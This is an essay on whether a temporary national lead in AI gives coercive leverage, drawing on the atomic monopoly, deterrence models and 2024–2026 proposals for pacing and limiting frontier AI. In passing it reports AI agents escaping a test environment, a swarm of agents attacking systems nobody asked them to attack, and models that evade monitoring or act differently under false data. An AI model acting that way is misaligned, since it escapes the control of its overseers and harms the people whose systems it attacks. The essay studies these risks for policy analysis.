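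A government could end this weakness in an emergency by taking over a company's models. Segal thinks China already has a more stable arrangement, because the Communist Party is clearly in charge of the country's technology companies. If China led in AI, its rivals would have less reason to hope that an AI company would refuse to cooperate.

The AI itself might also fail to follow orders, a risk Truman did not face with the atomic bomb. The Modern War Institute essay points out that controlling nuclear weapons mostly means controlling people, but that an advanced AI might outwit its makers or behave differently when an enemy feeds it false data. A leader that could not trust its AI to keep an attack small would have good reason not to start one. The rival might fear an accident, but giving in would not prevent one if the leader could not control the AI.

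### A rival that can retaliate

Fearon makes the strongest case that an AI lead would give little leverage. The Soviet Union resisted American pressure for four years without a bomb of its own. China and Russia now have second-strike forces, nuclear weapons that can survive an attack and be used to retaliate, so they should find it safer to refuse American demands than Stalin did.

Fearon's example is North Korea, which has less than half the population of South Korea and a tiny economy. Before nuclear weapons, such a country would have been almost helpless against a determined great power, but North Korea is now fairly safe from invasion. The United States, despite its much larger arsenal, has not persuaded it to stop building bombs. Fearon concludes that even a country made enormously richer by AI would gain little power to coerce a nuclear state over something vital.

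He compares a conflict between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. A militarily weaker state can win if it cares more about the outcome.

To escape this, the leader would have to destroy all the rival's nuclear weapons at once or build a nearly perfect defense against them. Suppose the leader would gain 60 units by disarming the rival and lose 10,000 if some weapons survived and hit its cities. It should attack only if the chance of failure is below about 0.6 percent.

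Fearon thinks such an attack would involve thousands of uncertain steps. If 1,000 independent steps all had to work and each was 99.9 percent reliable, the attack would have only a 37 percent chance of success. That estimate is too pessimistic because a real plan would have backups, but the leader would also have to know that its plan was good enough. To be 95 percent confident that its plan would fail less than 0.6 percent of the time, the leader would need about 500 realistic trials without a failure, and it could not hold any.

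The rival could make the task harder without advanced AI of its own. It could add decoys, disconnect its nuclear controls from outside networks, or hide small bombs in the leader's country. Russia is developing Poseidon, a long-range nuclear torpedo, apparently in part because it worries about American missile defenses. If AI made submarines easy to find at sea, Russia could put some in Lake Baikal.

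But most of these measures take time, and Fearon accepts that delays could matter. His argument also concerns conquest and vital interests, so it leaves more room for coercion over smaller matters or against countries without nuclear weapons. In Sechser and Fuhrmann's data, though, nuclear states were no more successful at coercion than other states, even against non-nuclear targets.

### Why superintelligence might succeed where the bomb failed

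In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote that the United States might have been able to turn its atomic monopoly into lasting control of the world, either by threatening to destroy any rival's nuclear industry or by negotiating a world government that alone held atomic weapons. The United States did neither. Bostrom argued that factors such as limited ambitions, uncertainty and the difficulty of coordinating their own people hold human governments back, but might not restrain a superintelligent AI.

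This history gives the early American arsenal too much credit, because it was small and the Americans did not know where most of the Soviet atomic plants were. But if those weaknesses partly caused the American failure, Bostrom's argument is stronger. A superintelligent AI might find a rival's plants, disable them without killing anyone and keep the rival from rebuilding. The leader could then extend its monopoly, which the United States could not have done with the bombers the Harmon committee assessed.

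More recently, Pruet and colleagues have cited *Situational Awareness* and *AI 2027*, two widely read essays that describe how rapid progress could turn a small lead into a decisive one. They also note that AI models have tended to improve at many tasks together, so the first developer to reach one important threshold may be the first to reach several.

Their own example of a sudden change is military planning. Suppose a supply route looks safe until the twelfth decision, when it turns into a trap. A planner that can look only ten decisions ahead will walk into it. An opponent whose AI goes from looking eleven decisions ahead to thirteen can now set such traps, after only a slight improvement. The side with the weaker planner might not notice how much its position had worsened.

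A report quoted in the Modern War Institute essay says that a country with the only superintelligence "might be as overwhelming as the Conquistadors to the Aztecs." Fearon objects that if people may assume an AI has any power the laws of physics allow, they can always imagine one that wins. Even an excellent weapon design needs factories, tests and trained users. AI could also help the side hiding its weapons, for example by controlling underwater drones that imitate missile submarines.

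These objections are convincing for the first months of a lead, but they are weaker if the lead lasts long enough for the leader to automate factories too.

### Why a monopoly might never form

A third view is that AI spreads too gradually for any country to have a meaningful monopoly. The scholar Jeffrey Ding, cited in the Modern War Institute essay, argues that general-purpose technologies such as electricity take years or decades to spread through an economy, and that a country's ability to adopt them often matters more than inventing them first. Former Navy Secretary Richard Danzig made a similar point about armed forces to Pruet and colleagues. If an army needs three years to learn to use a new model and its country leads by seven months, the rival will have a similar model well before the army is ready.

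The technology also spreads easily. On Epoch AI's index, the best open-weight models have been only about four months behind the best closed ones since January 2026. Klyman and Piliero point out in *AI and the A-bomb* (2024) that moving reactors or centrifuges across a border is fairly easy to notice, but almost nothing can stop people from copying a model once its developer has released it.

This fits the evidence on overall capability well but fits cyberattacks less well, because a government doesn't need to change its whole economy to use a hacking model. One office with the necessary computing power might be enough, much as a single bomb group at Roswell held all the American atomic bombers. Open release doesn't guarantee equality. In May 2025 the United States had about 75 percent of the world's AI computing performance and China 15 percent, according to Segal. Even with equally good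 models, the United States could have run about five times as many copies as China.

### Sabotage before the lead matures

A rival that expected superintelligence to be decisive would have reason to act before anyone built it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that this could keep the peace. As Hatz explains in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), the paper adapts the Cold War idea of mutual assured destruction into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction" (MAIM). Each power could attack the others' computing infrastructure, and this vulnerability might deter all of them from trying to dominate through superintelligence. On this view, a temporary monopoly would give little leverage because rivals would prevent it.

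Stalin could copy the American bomb but could not stop the United States from making more. Today an AI rival could hack or bomb a data center, though either might start a war.

Pruet and colleagues explain when a trailing rival would risk sabotaging the leader. Suppose sabotage has an even chance of stopping the leader and would bring retaliation that does the rival 100 units of harm. If the leader's success would do the rival only 30 units of harm, sabotage prevents an expected 15, which is less than the harm from retaliation, so the rival should wait. If the leader's success would do 500 units of harm, sabotage prevents an expected 250, so the rival should attack. Gradual progress is therefore less likely to provoke an attack than a sudden jump.

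MAIM also requires the rival to see what the leader is doing. Schelling's troops in Berlin marked a line that everyone could recognize, but nobody can say exactly where a dangerous AI project begins. A rival might attack a harmless training run or miss a dangerous one. Karl Mueller, another contributor to Kreps and colleagues, stresses that leaders act on what they believe about AI, so even a false fear of a disarming attack could lead to war. He also notes that the victim of a covert attack may not know whom to punish. An attacker that expects to stay hidden has less reason to fear retaliation, so sabotage could become common without making anyone more careful.

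The rival could also target the supply of chips. Ferguson suggests that China might claim the right to collect customs duties on Taiwan's imports in order to gain control of TSMC, which makes most of the world's advanced chips. This would use China's local advantage and leave Washington to decide whether to fight, as Stalin tried to do in Berlin. A state with a short lead in AI may therefore have to spend much of that time deterring its rival.

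### Evidence that would decide between these views

The leverage from a temporary AI monopoly largely depends on whether AI improves smoothly or in jumps, and the evidence from 2026 is mixed. On broad measures, the gap between the United States and China was a matter of months, which supports smooth improvement. But in hacking, a similar gap produced a score of 20 against zero on the most serious attacks. Pruet and colleagues call this uneven pattern "spiky AI". It suggests that a country could briefly have a monopoly in one dangerous skill without leading by much overall.

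Several other findings would help:

- Whether older AI is good enough for defense. If a model seven months behind can protect a network from the newest attacker, a lead gives much less leverage. UK AISI and CAISI's simulated company network had no active defenders, so their test did not address this.
- How fast designs become weapons. If AI can produce working sensors and missile defenses in months, a rival may not have time for the countermeasures that Fearon describes. If factories and testing still take years, it probably will.
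- Whether the lead grows. A gap of more than fourteen months, despite distillation and open release, would be the widest since 2023 and would weaken the argument that AI spreads too fast for a monopoly.
- How quickly a government could use its AI. Pruet and colleagues propose measuring the time between a decision to use a country's computing power for a national purpose and the moment it is ready. A delay as long as the weeks needed to assemble the atomic bombs of mid-1948 would take up a noticeable part of a seven-month lead.

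The evidence so far favors Fearon's view for demands that touch a nuclear rival's vital interests. Today's leads are short, and no public test shows that AI can disarm such a state. For smaller demands, cyberattacks could make threats more believable than Truman's were, but the value of these attacks depends on how fast the rival can repair the damage. The case for decisive superintelligence rests mostly on abilities that nobody has demonstrated. A leader that developed such abilities might have reason to keep them secret, so rivals could not safely conclude from the lack of a demonstration that they did not exist.

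## Proposals to trade an AI lead for international control

If a lead in AI is a weak threat against a nuclear rival, the leader might do better to offer something in return for restraint. Truman's government tried this with the Baruch Plan and failed. Since 2024 several people have proposed bargains over AI, and in late 2026 the leading American companies and the US and Chinese governments began to discuss limits.

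### How far the Baruch Plan is a guide

Zaidi and Dafoe drew nine lessons from the episode, mostly about how governments behave. A proposal that normally seems extreme can become official policy after a big enough shock. Such a proposal probably needs support from people who care mainly about national power, and that support may be cynical. Agreement is hard to reach, and even pursuing it can hurt a country diplomatically and technologically.

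They also warn against relying too much on the outcome, because this was a single case and one large shock could have changed it. They think the decisions along the way are better evidence. This seems right, because any American negotiator would have faced the question of which side should go first.

Zaidi and Dafoe note that the strategic value of nuclear weapons levels off once a country has a second-strike force. A country with a few hundred warheads can therefore deter one with thousands. They see no obvious level at which more AI stops being useful, so a country that agreed to limit its AI while behind might never feel safe with the bargain.

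Hatz reviewed 43 works that apply nuclear history to AI and defends the comparison against critics who think the technologies are too different. Most of these works don't depend on the technologies being similar, because they use the history for concepts, for warnings about what fails, or to make bold proposals respectable. The Baruch Plan mostly serves as a warning. In a 2025 study from the review, Boudreaux and colleagues argue that rivals will not see a plan as fair if it locks in one country's technological advantage. They contrast the Baruch Plan with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which they think became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other.

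That warning is a little too broad. The treaty also locked in an advantage by letting five countries keep their bombs, yet most of the world signed it. Most of those countries had no bomb program to give up, whereas the Soviet Union in 1946 had one and expected it to succeed. An unequal bargain over AI might therefore attract countries that don't expect to build the most advanced models, but not China.

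### A coalition that shares the benefits

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed such a bargain in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. A coalition of democracies would gain a clear lead in AI, even if only a temporary one, by securing its supply chain, building quickly and keeping chips from its adversaries. It would use the lead to achieve military superiority, and would offer more and more countries a share of AI's benefits in return for supporting its strategy of promoting democracy. Amodei hoped that the remaining adversaries would become isolated enough to accept the same terms and stop competing. He compared the offer to Atoms for Peace, the 1950s American program to share civilian nuclear technology.

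In the simple model, the benefits are a side payment, S, like Iran's oil, and reduce the loss from yielding to V + R − S. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country without advanced AI values its freedom to compete (V) at 5, expects to lose 10 to later demands (R), and values the benefits (S) at 20. It gains 5 by yielding, so it joins without any threat. If V is 100 and R is 50 for China, the same benefits still leave it with a loss of 130, which threats would have to outweigh.

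The benefits may also be worth less than they look. Stalin never got the oil concession he negotiated with Iran, and the coalition could similarly cut off access to its models. Other countries can download free models only a few months behind the best closed ones.

In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, Tegmark calls this "entente" strategy fundamentally flawed and against American security interests, whatever one's politics. Bauschard (2026) asks in *The Race to What?* how China would react to an overwhelming American lead, and why anyone should assume the United States would still control AI powerful enough to provide one.

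Amodei himself has since become more worried about controlling AI. In June 2026, he wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (Amodei, 2026) that measures such as transparency laws and export controls on chips were "not enough". By September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he wanted companies to slow down, because AI was increasingly building its own successors and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He proposed putting outside evaluators inside each company, then setting common limits among companies in democracies, and finally coordinating with authoritarian governments as far as possible. He thought even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger.

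Amodei still wanted to keep the American lead. In November, his *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) supported both coordination with China and "holding the line on export controls". Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) agrees that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. But Beijing would be accepting limits from a country that was also trying to stop it from catching up. A reader's letter in The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* (2026), calls it unrealistic to expect China to negotiate after Amodei's talk of a "grave danger". Amodei could easily change his wording, but the export controls would remain.

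### Limits that stop the leader first

In *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote that stopping superintelligence would take something like a global surveillance regime, and that even this might fail. On 30 November 2026 Altman and Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, made a less drastic proposal in *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, the limits could loosen as safety methods improved, and a company would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each limit.

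The suggested yardstick, perplexity, comes from *Perplexity and Intelligence* by OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026). It measures how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 8 is, on average, as unsure of what comes next as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options. A lower perplexity means better prediction, so a limit would forbid models with a perplexity below a set number.

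The leader would reach such a limit first, while a follower could continue until it reached it too. This reverses the order of the Baruch Plan, which required the country that was behind to open itself to inspection first.

Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* allows a rough estimate of how soon the limit would erase the leader's advantage. Among open-weight reasoning models, capability rose 52 percent as fast at a fixed perplexity as it did at the open-weight frontier, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 35 to 75 percent. If a leader at the limit improved at 52 percent of its normal speed while a rival seven months behind kept its normal speed, the gap would shrink by 0.48 months every month and close in about fifteen months. The ends of the interval give eleven and twenty-eight months. Ivanov is unsure whether the trend applies to the best closed models, especially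 once a limit pushes companies to look for other ways to improve.

Losing a lead slowly is much less dangerous than scrapping one's bombs, because the leader keeps its existing models and can resume training. By the earlier inequality, going first makes sense if q > L / (G + L), where q is the chance that the other side does its part. If the gain, G, is 30 and the leader would notice a breach within weeks, so that its loss, L, is only 5, q must be above 14 percent. If a breach could stay hidden until the rival was far ahead, the leader might lose 90, and q would have to be above 75 percent, as in the Baruch Plan example.

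The proposal depends on inspection, but Constantin points out that Altman and Brockman did not say who would check compliance, where the first limit would be or what would happen to a company that broke it. They said that OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped from a closed test environment, "at a real competitive cost". A company can evidently stop first, but OpenAI's rivals benefited from the pause without having to promise anything.

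### Kaplan's objections

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed OpenAI's perplexity figures and published Anthropic's in return. But he thinks perplexity would make a poor limit on its own. It measures only pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, and not reinforcement learning, in which the model practices tasks such as coding and receives rewards for good results.

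*Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网科技, gives his figures for four OpenAI models. GPT-4o and o1 predicted text almost equally well but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal capability index. GPT-4.5 predicted text better than o3 but scored 137, while o3 scored 149. A perplexity limit would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

Kaplan also thinks companies could evade the limit with almost no drawback by changing their training so that the number looked worse while the model stayed as strong. And a limit on pretraining alone would push them toward more reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce misaligned behavior. Anthropic has evidence that flawed training environments contributed to some recent incidents.

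A perplexity limit is simple to state, like the Acheson–Lilienthal ban on national separation plants, but the company subject to it would measure perplexity itself and could shift the result. Kaplan would also track a finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research. These measures relate more directly to the danger, but outsiders would need deep access to a company to check them.

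Amodei's embedded evaluators would have that access, and Anthropic has started working with some without waiting for its competitors. The leader risks more by this kind of openness than the United States would have in 1948, because a visitor to an AI company could learn a training method worth months of work.

The US government has so far left enforcement to the companies. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a voluntary September 2026 agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

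### The talks between Washington and Beijing

Limits among American companies would not bind China. At a summit in September 2026, the American and Chinese governments announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without giving details, while the Chinese account said AI should stay "always under human control".

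Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) notes that this agreement did not appear in any written statement. Inspectors could hardly verify such a promise, since an army could remove the human approval step by changing its software. The incident channel is useful because it costs little and each government can see whether the other answers.

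| Proposal | Who stops first | What the leader keeps | What outsiders can inspect | Who punishes a breach |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | The Soviet Union, which opens its territory | Its bombs, until the last stage | Mines and atomic plants | The Security Council, without a veto |
| Amodei's coalition, 2024 | The rival | Its AI and its military lead | Not specified | The coalition, by withdrawing benefits |
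| Amodei's pacing plan, 2026 | Companies in democracies | Its lead and its export controls | Training inside companies, through evaluators | The US government, if Congress passes a law |
| Altman and Brockman's limits, 2026 | Whichever company leads | Existing models and gains from reinforcement learning | Published perplexity, and finished models if companies adopt Kaplan's measures | Not specified |
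| US–China talks, 2026 | Nobody | Everything | Whether the other side reports incidents | Nobody |

### Chips are easier to control than weights

An agreement with China would probably have to start with hardware. Advanced chips come from a few factories, and large data centers are hard to hide from satellites. Sastry and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, argue that this gives governments a way to control AI that data and algorithms do not. Baker, whom Hatz also reviews, thinks verifying an AI treaty could be about as manageable as verifying past nuclear treaties if inspectors focused on chips and developed their methods in advance.

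Revealing locations would also be a smaller concession than it would have been for Stalin, because both governments can already find most of each other's big data centers. Inspections inside them would be more intrusive, because inspectors might learn what a company was training and how.

Chips are harder to detect than uranium, though, because they are not radioactive. A model's weights, the numbers that training produces, are even harder to detect. Anyone with a copy can make another, so a government could delete a dangerous model in front of inspectors and keep a copy on a disk elsewhere. An agreement could more easily restrict the computing power needed to run many copies than the weights themselves.

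Better algorithms would then weaken the agreement. Suppose a treaty requires inspection of any site with at least 100,000 chips, because a dangerous model needs that many. If algorithms halve that number every year, 12,500 chips are enough after three years, and a site that size is easier to hide. The negotiators would have to keep lowering the threshold. The planners of 1946 did not have this problem, because every bomb needed uranium.

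### When to make an offer

A leader has good reasons to offer terms early. Talks as long as those on the Baruch Plan would outlast any recent American lead in AI. A leader seven months ahead can slow down somewhat without falling behind, but it loses this freedom once a rival draws level. It also cannot count on secrecy to preserve the lead. Ord points to the Soviet spies at Los Alamos and expects key ideas to leak from AI projects too. If they do, a leader that put off its safety work until the last moment might have very little time for it.

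The case for waiting is that China, like Stalin, may expect to catch up soon and see no reason to accept permanent limits. Boudreaux and colleagues doubt that the major powers will reach a broad agreement until they share an idea of what stability in AI means, which may take rough equality or a serious accident. An early treaty could also adopt a poor measure, as Kaplan's figures for GPT-4.5 and o3 suggest. But Hatz cites a model by Stafford and colleagues in which closely matched competitors are a particular risk.

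The answer probably depends on what the leader offers. It can pause training, share incident reports and admit evaluators early, because it can stop doing any of these if the other side does not respond. Chips would be a more attractive offer to China, and Washington could sell them in quarterly batches, each conditional on an inspection of the previous batch. This would divide the exchange into small steps, which was impossible with a survey of Soviet territory. But Washington could not recall chips already delivered, and Amodei would not sell them at all. Without chips, the United States has mainly its own restraint to trade. China might well benefit from that restraint and keep going, and Washington would then have lost some months of its lead.
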